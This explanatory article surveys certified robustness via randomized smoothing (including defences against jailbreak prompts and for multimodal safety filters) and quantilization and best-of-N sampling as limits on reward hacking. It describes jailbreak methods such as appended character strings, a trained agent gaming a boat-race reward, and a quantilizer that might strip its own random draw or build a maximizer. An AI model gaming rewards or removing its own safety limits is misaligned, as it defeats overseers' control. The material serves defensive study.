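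To see why the formula holds, suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on a share *p* of the noisy copies, and an attacker then moves the image by a distance *d*. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image and overlaps the old cloud. The attack lowers this share most if the base classifier's errors lie where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. With Gaussian noise, those are the points furthest in the direction of the move. The worst possible base classifier therefore answers "cat" up to a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and something else beyond it.

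Since a share *p* of the original copies lies on the cat side, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from the original image. After the move, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*, and the cat share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). This share stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Every other base classifier with the same *p* has at least as large a cat share after the move. Cohen and colleagues also prove that *p* alone can't justify a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond that distance.

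The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one colour value by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each. Attack tests commonly limit each change to 8 steps, and changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by that much gives a distance of about 1.74.

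More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, which contains ordinary-sized photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.25. That classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. At a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, which certified only 12% of images and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. The base classifier also has to train on noisy images, because otherwise it would never have seen any like them.

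### What a certificate costs

Suppose σ is 0.5, the permitted error rate is 0.001, and all *n* samples get the same label. The lower bound on that label's share is then the value *p* at which all *n* samples would get the label with probability 0.001, so *p*ⁿ = 0.001 and *p* = 0.001^(1/*n*).

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
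| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Taking a thousand times as many samples multiplies the certified radius by only about 2.5. These radii are the largest possible for each number of samples. Even if the base classifier gave every image the same label, so that the true radius was unlimited, 100,000 samples would certify a radius of at most 1.91 at this noise level. Certifying the distance of 1.74 would take about 27,000 samples, all given the same label.

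Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. A prediction without a certified radius needed only 100 samples and took 0.15 seconds.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the user only wants to know whether a particular radius holds. For example, if an image's label is plainly unstable after ten copies, there is no need to test another 99,990. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives methods that update the bound as samples arrive and stop once the answer is clear. Choosing when to stop based on the results would normally raise the error rate, so the methods divide the permitted 0.1% among all the points at which they might stop. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether radii between 0.5 and 2 held took about 500 to 2,700 samples on average.

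### Where chance enters

Despite the method's name, the smoothed classifier is a fixed function. For a given input, each label has an exact probability of being predicted when random noise is added, and the smoothed classifier always returns the most probable label. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) contrasts this ideal classifier with the one used in practice, which takes a vote over a limited number of noise samples, so its answer for the same input can change between calls.

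The proof of the radius applies to the ideal classifier, so it doesn't depend on the random draws being unpredictable. An attacker who knows the base classifier, the noise level and the formula still can't change the ideal classifier's prediction inside the radius. Randomness matters only because *p* is estimated from samples. The error rate of 0.1% is the probability that sampling produces a radius within which the ideal classifier's prediction can change, and it applies to each certificate separately.

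The estimate requires noise drawn independently of the image. If an attacker knows the noise patterns before choosing the image, they can search for an image on which those patterns all give the same label, even though most other noise would not. A known seed therefore invalidates the certificate, as it did in the experiments by Lucas and colleagues. Publishing the patterns after the image is chosen does not invalidate the certificate for that image.

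The sampled vote can be unreliable even when the certificate is correct. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the label's true share is 99%, which gives a radius of 1.16. If an attacker moves the image by 1.1, the share may fall to 55%. The ideal classifier's answer is unchanged, but the vote is now close, and the attacker can resubmit the image until a sampled vote goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues have the classifier abstain when the vote is close, which keeps the chance of a wrong answer on any one call below a set limit. However, the attacker can then make it abstain on most calls. With a limit of 0.1%, the classifier also abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs when it used 100 samples, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

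Sampling error can also hinder an attacker. Maho and colleagues ran three attacks that see only the final label and can make up to 2,000 queries. All three were less successful when the vote used fewer samples, because they search for the point where the label changes, and a small vote gives inconsistent labels near that point. The changes needed to fool the classifier were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. A defender facing only such attackers may therefore prefer a small vote with little noise, whereas certifying a large radius requires many samples and a lot of noise. The certificate does not cover this extra protection, which may disappear against attackers who know the model's internals.

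Voráček found that randomness can also improve the lower bound itself. If the true share is above 93.3%, the standard bound from 100 samples can never be too high, so it leaves part of the permitted error unused. Voráček's version draws one extra number *w* uniformly between 0 and 1, and when all 100 samples agree, the bound becomes (0.001/*w*)^(1/100). When *w* is one half, the bound is 94.0% instead of 93.3%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.75 to 0.78. The error rate is still 0.1%, provided nobody redraws *w* to get a smaller value. No fixed rule can match this bound, because the limit on errors has to hold for every possible true share. The gain is small, and it comes from a tighter statistical estimate rather than from any effect on the attacker.

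### Smoothing without sampling

If the noise has few enough possible values, a computer can try them all. The shares are then exact, so the 0.1% no longer applies.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces random sampling with a full enumeration, for attackers who can change the pixels in one small square however they like, as with a sticker on a stop sign. The method hides most of the image instead of adding noise. The base classifier receives only a vertical band four pixels wide, and its prediction from that band counts as one vote. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide, so there are 32 possible bands (those at the right-hand edge wrap around), and 32 passes through the network cover them all. Earlier methods that hid pixels at random needed 10,000 to 100,000 passes.

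The certificate comes from counting the votes a patch can change. A square patch five pixels wide touches at most 8 of the 32 bands, wherever the attacker puts it, so it can move at most 8 votes from the leading label to another. If "stop sign" leads by 25 votes to 7, it still leads by 17 to 15 after the worst possible patch. Levine and Feizi's method certified the correct label for 57.6% of test photographs and correctly classified 83.8% of unaltered ones.

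Removing the sampling improved the certificates as well as the speed. In a like-for-like comparison, trying every band certified 57.4% of photographs, compared with 50.4% when bands were sampled at random. The sampled version loses some certificates to the safety margin in its estimate. It must also count every vote not won by the leading label as going to a single rival, while the exact version uses the actual vote count for each label.

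The method works because the attacker's pixels are next to each other. If the attacker could choose scattered pixels, bands would be a poor defence, since five pixels could spoil most of them. The usual defence then is to show the base classifier a scattered selection of pixels too. For small images of handwritten digits, one such method keeps 45 of 784 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways.

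Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, then removed the sampling for attacks that may change every pixel, with a limit on the *sum* of the changes (the L1 distance). Their noise replaces each colour value with something coarser. It draws a threshold between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level, and records only which side of the threshold the value is on. If the threshold is above 1, the value disappears completely. (This describes the case where λ is at least one half.)

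An attacker who changes a value by δ affects the outcome only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability δ/2λ. The probability that at least one value in the image comes out differently is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is the L1 distance divided by 2λ. Suppose λ is 2, the leading label has 90% of the votes, and its rival has 10%. Changes that add up to 1 can shift each share by at most 25 percentage points, so the leading label keeps at least 65% and the rival gets at most 35%.

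A sum of probabilities is an upper limit even if the thresholds depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single number and add a fixed offset to it for each threshold, wrapping around at 2λ. Since image files store colour values in steps of 1/255, only 2λ × 255 threshold values make any difference. For λ = 2, that means 1,020 passes, compared with 1,020^3,072 for independent thresholds. The offsets come from a stored seed, which doesn't have to be secret because the guarantee holds for any offsets.

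At the highest noise level tested, the exact method certified a CIFAR-10 photograph in 0.41 seconds, while sampling with 100,000 draws took 13.44 seconds. At an L1 distance of 4, the exact method certified 36% of photographs and sampling certified 27%. Part of this gain came from the new kind of noise, which leaves photographs easier for the base classifier to label.

This shortcut doesn't work for Gaussian noise, which relies on the 3,072 random numbers being independent. Suppose the same random number were added to every colour value to reduce the number of draws. A base classifier might look only at whether one value exceeds another by more than 0.4, and the shared noise would cancel out. Changing the two values from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 would then move the vote from 100% to 0%, however strong the noise was. Independent noise prevents this by blurring every direction in which an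 attacker might move, but even if each random number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ combinations to check. Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other measures of distance. An L2 method from about the same time avoids sampling, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of values.

### Text classifiers and safety filters

Gaussian noise makes little sense for words, so smoothing for text deletes, hides or replaces tokens at random. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers against insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. It uses only random deletions as noise, which is enough because they sometimes reduce two similar texts to the same text.

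Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion, and an attacker inserts four tokens into an email. All four are deleted in about 66% of the noisy copies (0.9⁴), and what remains in those copies has the same distribution as for the original email. If 80% of the original email's noisy copies were labeled "spam", at least 0.9⁴ × 80%, or about 52%, still are after the attack. The email therefore stays spam whatever the four tokens are and wherever the attacker puts them. With five tokens, the guaranteed share drops below one half.

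A deletion rate that suits a long text may leave nothing of a short one. AdaptDel raises the rate with length, so about the same number of tokens survives. The rate then differs between the original text and an edited one, which makes the proof harder. On reviews, spam and unreliable news, the certified number of edits rose by more than 50% on average, while ordinary accuracy fell by up to two percentage points. Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts within the certified limit grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions, so this probably amounts to about five more edits. A prediction takes 1,000 samples and a certificate takes 4,000.

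For spam, this is fairly close to the real threat, because spammers insert words and misspell others. But the certificate does not cover a complete paraphrase, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a proxy for preserving meaning. The certificate can also cover texts that *should* get a different label. Inserting "not" into a film review may reverse its meaning, yet a certificate for one edit guarantees that the label will not change.

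Filters that judge text and images together need a joint certificate, because an attacker can alter both, and small changes to each may together change the answer even if neither would alone. The content can also be harmful only in combination, as when a harmless picture and a harmless caption form a hateful message. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, combine Gaussian noise on the image with random replacement of tokens that an attacker may have appended to the text. They tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether a text and an image break a safety policy. Among the examples that received any certificate, the certificate covered about three appended tokens on average. With one appended token, it also covered an average image change of 3.76 on Cohen and colleagues' distance scale. Hardly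 any example had a certificate for five or more appended tokens. Certifying each example took 10,000 samples and about 500 seconds on an H100, a powerful graphics card.

These certificates guarantee much less than those for photographs. The noise replaces each appended token with probability 25%, so only one copy in 64 loses all three tokens when three are appended. That is too few to guarantee anything about the majority verdict. Delattre and colleagues instead certify that the filter will call at least 0.0046% of noisy copies unsafe. If the true share is exactly 0.0046%, 10,000 samples contain no unsafe verdict 63% of the time. The filter would need about 65,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and it would have to block the input because of that one verdict. This rule would also block any harmless input that gets an occasional unsafe verdict.

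The certificate is weaker still if the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the text. It then covers an average of a third of a token, so most examples have no certified protection against even one change. Delattre and colleagues attribute this partly to the task itself, since changing one or two words is often enough to turn an unsafe request into a safe one.

### Defences against harmful prompts

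Chatbot developers mainly want to stop prompts that trick a model into answering a dangerous request. SmoothLLM, an early smoothing defence, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and refuses if at least half of the copies lead to a refusal. It works against attacks that append a string of odd characters, because changing a few of those characters can make the attack fail.

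As with images, voting helps if the probability *a* that each copy leads to a refusal is well above one half. But voting makes a weak defence worse. If *a* is 40%, voting over ten copies produces a refusal 37% of the time, and voting over a hundred copies does so about 3% of the time.

The guarantee therefore depends on where *a* comes from. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the original certificate, which derives *a* from the assumption that changing *k* characters in the appended string always disables the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to survive such changes with a small probability. Both results depend on an assumption about the attack, whereas Cohen and colleagues' radius holds for every change within a given distance. An attacker who writes a string that survives typing errors falls outside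 the assumption. The relaxed version also assumes that the attacker can't see the random seeds, so its guarantee needs an unpredictable draw.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a second step that repairs each damaged copy, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, so that the model receives normal text. Their theorem guarantees a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

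*a* ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2*N*)).

Here *N* is the number of copies. For a 99% chance of refusal, *a* must be at least 98% with ten copies, or 65% with a hundred. These figures are correct for voting, but they don't certify refusal for any set of altered prompts. Someone still has to measure *a* for each attack, and a value measured on one attack doesn't apply to the next.

A certificate that covers every prompt within a certain number of changes would be more useful. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims to provide one by hiding a random part of the prompt's tokens and taking a vote over 100,000 samples. With 70% of the tokens visible, it reports an average certificate of more than 14 changed tokens. This can't be right, because a single changed token is visible in 70% of the samples and would decide the vote if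 the model obeyed it whenever it appeared. The theorem mistakenly requires a smaller lead between the two labels than its own proof does. With the correct condition, the method can't certify even one changed token at this setting.

Hiding more of the prompt would allow a valid certificate. With 10% of the tokens visible, the correct condition permits up to six changed tokens if the vote is almost unanimous. But at that setting the model answered only 34% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% when it could see 70% of the tokens. Six tokens is also fewer than the 20 or so that a well-known automated attack typically appends, and attackers who rephrase a request as a story or a plea for help may change every token.

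## Quantilization: limiting an optimizer by drawing at random

A classifier can put its answer to a vote because it has only a few labels to choose from, but an agent that plans its own actions may have thousands of options. If it always takes the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose options whose value is overestimated. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) describes an agent that other researchers had trained on a boat-racing game. The agent collected a high reward by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

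In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by estimated value, then draws at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. The base distribution might be the probabilities with which a competent person would take each action. In that case, a quantilizer with *q* at 100% imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer restricted to actions the person might take.

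### The bound on hidden costs

Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability *γ*(*a*)/*q* and never takes the others. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*.) So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

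Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the value estimate leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking *a*, its average hidden cost is

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The sum on the right is the average hidden cost of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, states that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, or why.

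For example, an optimizer might have 1,000 equally likely actions with estimated values from 1 to 1,000, where the top-scoring action does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the others do none.

| Rule | Average estimated value | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 4.5% | 978 | 22.2 | 955.8 |
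| Quantilizer, *q* = 1% | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The people running the agent see only the estimated value, which keeps rising as *q* falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the table, most of the loss occurs between *q* = 1% and the maximizer.

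To choose *q* sensibly, the designer needs some limit *k* on the average hidden cost of the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee as follows: the true value is at least the quantilizer's average estimated value minus *k*/*q*. In the example, the best guarantee comes from a *q* of about 4.5% when *k* is 1 and about 14% when *k* is 10.

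Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal among rules that satisfy the same bound. A rule that satisfies the bound for every possible cost must satisfy it when the cost falls on a single action, so the probability of each action *a* is capped at *γ*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer achieves the highest average estimated value under these caps by giving the best action its full cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with *q* at 10%, the cap is 1% for each action, so the top 100 actions use up all the probability.

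### Whether the draw is needed

The caps also determine when a fixed choice is good enough. An agent that always takes the same action takes it with probability 1, so it stays under the cap only if *γ*(*a*) is at least *q*. With *q* at 10%, the action must have a probability of at least 10% under the base distribution. This may be true of a yes-or-no decision, but almost never of a detailed plan or a page of text. None of the 1,000 actions in the example qualifies, since each has a base probability of 0.1%.

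When options are continuous, as steering angles are, each one can have a base probability of zero. Carey points out that the possible loss from any fixed choice is then unlimited, even for an agent that weighs estimated value against similarity to human behaviour and picks the action with the best total. Averaging the options does not solve the problem either, because the average of steering left and steering right around a tree is steering into it.

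A Bayesian with definite beliefs about the hidden cost still doesn't need to choose at random. If the cost of 1,000 is equally likely to fall on any of the 1,000 actions, always taking the top one has an expected true value of 999. If there is a 50% chance that the cost falls on the top action, and it is otherwise equally likely to fall on any other, the agent should always take the second-best action, which is worth 998.5 on average. Both fixed choices beat every quantilizer in the table. But they depend on the designer being right about where the harm is likely, whereas the quantilizer's bound requires only that the base distribution does little harm on average.

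The draw can be made in advance, and often it doesn't have to be secret. A designer could choose a seed today that will select the 37th-best of the top 100 actions next year. If the hidden costs don't depend on the seed, the average over all the seeds the designer might have chosen is still 10. An oversight in the value estimate normally meets this condition, since the mistake was there before anyone picked a seed. Once the seed is chosen, the agent is a fixed program whose action costs either 1,000 or nothing, and the bound applies to the designer's random choice of program.

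The quantilizer's guarantee fails if an opponent knows the seed and can tamper with the actions or their estimated values. If the seed selects the 37th-best action, the opponent only needs to make that action the harmful one. The opponent could be another AI system that proposes the plans the quantilizer chooses from. In that case, the designer should make the draw after the list of options and their scores are final, as with the reviewer's dice.

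### Would an agent keep the draw?

A quantilizer clever enough to rewrite its own program might remove the random draw. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a mathematical essay on agents that randomize, explains why by applying the convexity argument to the agent's own program. An agent that judges outcomes by the estimated values in the table would therefore expect to gain 49.5 by replacing the 0.1-quantilizer with a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilize.

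The essay proposes changing what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent assumes that its utility function is a faulty copy of the true one and that the error is small on average under the base distribution. It then judges each rule by how well the rule would do under the least favorable true utility function that fits this assumption.

The worst case is easy to work out. An imagined opponent with a budget of *k* for the average hidden cost does the most damage by concentrating it on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is *r*, the agent loses *rk*. The agent therefore maximizes

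average estimated value − *rk*.

In the example, a maximizer has an *r* of 1,000 and a *k* of 1, so it scores zero. The quantilizer with *q* at 4.5% scores 955.8. The agent can see that, by this measure, removing the draw would be a very bad decision. As in the minimax theorem, the imagined opponent knows the rule but not the draw.

The essay also proves that such an agent can keep learning without ever expecting to gain by adopting a different goal. To do this, the agent has to update its set of possible utility functions in a way that accounts for what it would have done in situations that never arose. This is a good answer to the claim that randomizing agents must be unstable, but it doesn't show how to train an agent that permanently distrusts its own utility function in exactly this way.

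An ordinary quantilizer also has some protection against rewriting itself or building a maximizer, because these are actions like any other. If a person would do this once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000. MIRI makes a similar point about quantilizers that might delegate their decisions to a maximizer. However, these small chances can add up over many decisions.

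### What the base distribution has to guarantee

The bound limits how much worse than the base distribution a quantilizer can be, so the bound is worthless if the base distribution is poor. If human operators cause a serious accident in one decision out of 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them might cause one in 100. This happens if all the accidents come from shortcuts that rank in the top 1%, which is quite plausible when shortcuts save money.

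Hidden benefits can cause a different problem. Say that half of the base distribution's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But a 0.5-quantilizer might draw only from the costly half and lose 100 every time. Carey gives the general limit on the loss: if no action has a hidden benefit greater than *b*, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

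*k*/*q* + *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

With *k* at zero, *b* at 100 and *q* at 50%, this gives the loss of 100. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If only the costs are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from quantilizing. Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks where the estimate may miss harms but is unlikely to miss large benefits.

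Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that observe a reward that may differ from the true reward by any amount. For every world such an agent might be in, there is another where it observes the same rewards but the true rewards are reversed. The agent behaves the same way in both, so it can't do well in both. They find that randomizing helps when places where the true reward is high greatly outnumber places where it only appears high. If 500 places are good and 10 others only appear to be excellent, a maximizer goes to one of the 10, while an agent that picks among all 510 at random ends up in one of them about 2% of the time.

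One objection is that a quantilizer resembles a maximizer with a very short output. In a long list of random draws from the base distribution, roughly one entry in every 1/*q* belongs to the top fraction *q*, so a maximizer that can only name one of the first 1/*q* or so entries will find an action about as good as the quantilizer's. Naming one of 1/*q* entries takes log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer and about 20 bits when *q* is one in a million. On this argument, if restricting an AI system to a few bits of output isn't a satisfactory safety measure, then neither is quantilizing.

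The comparison is right about performance, but how much harm 20 bits of selection can do depends on the base distribution. If the options are ordinary human actions, the result can be about as unusual as a one-in-a-million human decision. Selecting among computer programs might produce a dangerous one, but only if the base distribution already made that program fairly likely. The objection is therefore a good argument against a very small *q* and against base distributions that nobody would have reason to trust, but a much weaker one against a 0.1-quantilizer of careful human behaviour.

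A quantilizer that draws from the actions a careful person might take can't do much that the person couldn't. In a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind judged that limited optimization sacrifices too much capability. It can do so because the bound restricts excellent actions as strictly as harmful ones. If a person would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer of that person finds it at most once in ten million. A modern language model is a more capable base distribution, and may give a reasonable probability to answers that very few people could write. But the designer then has to trust the model's ordinary behaviour instead of a person's.

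### Early experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in which the reward didn't match the real aim:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the reward measured how far to the right it was.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to keep moving forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned.
- In Video Pinball, the player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward counted only the points.

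People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations of the three tasks. Carey ranked these by the faulty reward and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction *q*, with *q* between 1% and 50%. For comparison, Carey also trained networks to imitate all the demonstrations, and standard reinforcement learning agents to maximize the faulty reward.

In all three tasks, the maximizers exploited the faulty reward and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers' results were disappointing. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* at 1% did substantially better than imitation, but those with a larger *q* hardly improved on it. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

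These experiments are better evidence about choosing good demonstrations than about randomness. The networks only approximated the top fraction of the base distribution, and in Hopper the robot used the average of the movements that the network predicted for each joint instead of drawing one at random. The most successful quantilizer therefore got its advantage from learning from the best 1% of demonstrations, about 38 of them, rather than from a random draw at each step.

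### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-*N* sampling, which is now widely used with language models, limits optimization in a similar way, though it wasn't designed to. The language model generates *N* answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and best-of-*N* returns the one with the highest score. If the language model gives a particular answer with probability *p*, that answer appears among the *N* with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is at most *Np*. Best-of-*N* can only return an answer that appears, so it makes no answer more than *N* times as likely as the language model does, and its average hidden cost is at most *N* times the language model's.

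This is the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*, but best-of-*N* has a lower average estimated value. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-10 has an average hidden cost of almost 10, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer, but its average estimated value is only about 910, compared with 950.5. It is lower because 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) none of the ten draws is in the top tenth, so best-of-10 picks an action below it.

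A larger *N* gives the model more chances to produce a good answer, but it also loosens the bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) quantified this tradeoff in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of *ε*² on the model's ordinary answers, and they compare best-of-*N* with a good way of answering that doesn't depart too far from the model. Best-of-*N*'s shortfall has two parts, the first of which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a really good answer.

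The second part is √(*Nε*²), which grows with *N*. A larger batch is also more likely to contain one of the rare answers that the reward model badly overrates, and best-of-*N* then picks it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error *ε* of 0.01, this part is 0.1 when *N* is 100 and 1 when *N* is 10,000. Since 1 is the full range of the reward, the guarantee then rules nothing out. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the actual loss grows with *N* at about this rate.

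Even with the best *N*, the shortfall can be proportional to *ε*^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to *ε*. If *ε* is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues therefore separate the number of samples from the strength of the optimization. Their method works like this:

1. Generate *N* answers and score them.
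2. Give each answer a weight of (score − *λ*)/*β* if its score is above a threshold *λ*, and zero otherwise. Choose *λ* so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a batch of answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The designer sets *β*, and a larger value makes the method more cautious. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. An answer that scores 0.95 becomes 10 times as likely as it was under the model, and one with a perfect score becomes 20 times as likely. Generating more answers makes the method follow these multipliers more closely but doesn't increase them, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as *N* grows.

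A 0.1-quantilizer would make every answer above 0.9 exactly ten times as likely. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* shows that quantilizing is the best response to an assumed limit on the reward model's average error. If the limit is on the average squared error instead, the best response is a rule like the one Huang and colleagues use, whose probabilities rise linearly above a threshold. A limit on squared error rules out the most extreme mistakes on fairly common answers, so it is reasonable to favour the top scores a little more.

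They tested the method on school mathematics problems, harder competition problems, and mathematics and chemistry exam questions. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. The table shows how the two methods changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, on the school mathematics problems when *N* was 8,192.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-*N* | Pessimistic sampling |
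|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, generating 8,192 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one was worse than generating a single answer. Pessimistic sampling avoided this loss but gained almost nothing. With the two strongest reward models, pessimistic sampling made no clear difference, and many of the differences on the other tests were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimistic sampling, because Huang and colleagues used the best *β* they found for it but held *N* at 8,192 for best-of-*N*. A designer who can check a sample of answers could use best-of-*N* with a smaller *N* instead.

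### Finding the right amount of optimization

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as *N* increases, the average true reward of best-of-*N* changes direction at most once. If it rises at first, a designer can keep increasing *N* until it starts to fall, without missing a higher peak at some larger *N*.

To find the peak, a program called HedgeTune requires some answers scored by both the reward model and a judge the designer trusts. The judge may be a larger model, too expensive to run on every answer. HedgeTune uses these scores to calculate the setting at which further optimization stops helping. It requires the judge only once, for calibration, but the setting may no longer be right if the model or its users change.

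Khalaf and colleagues also add a second layer of randomness. Their method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws a number from a Poisson distribution and adds one, so that there is always at least one answer. It then generates that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one as usual. This comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the original model. They measure nearness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. No answer's probability rises by more than a factor equal to the *average* number of answers generated, which the designer can set to any value of at least one, including fractions.

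Randomizing *N* doesn't prevent the reward model from being exploited, however. One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model that was accurate except on the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The average true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, whether that number was fixed or random. Choosing the right setting did help. A softer rule picks among the *N* answers at random but favours higher scores. Even when the reward model was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the best setting of this rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*N*, starting at around 50 samples.

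A second experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Small reward models were trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for the true reward, and in some runs a quarter of those preferences were deliberately wrong. When the true reward peaked and then declined, tuning any of the three methods avoided the decline. The best setting was to ignore the small model and return an ordinary answer if that model was misleading from the start.

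### Penalizing unusual answers

Limiting every answer's probability treats all unusual answers as equally suspect. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative for this reason, since a slightly unusual answer may be an unusually good one. They instead lower the scores of individual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict what the reward model computes internally for each one. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training examples, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward model's score and return the answer with the highest adjusted score.

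They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small open model, on three sets of problems. The network learned only from answers to the school mathematics problems. These are the accuracies when *N* was 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
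| Varied hard reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With a smaller, well-chosen *N*, the reward model alone reached 79.3% on school mathematics, only about two percentage points below the new method. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model completely and returning the most typical answer gave the best results. The penalty clearly helps there, but mainly because the reward model was so misleading.

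Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the instruction on how to present the final number, which they think is probably why the network rated it as unusual. A penalty that detects missing formatting will help on tests like these, but it may not detect a dangerous answer that follows the instructions.

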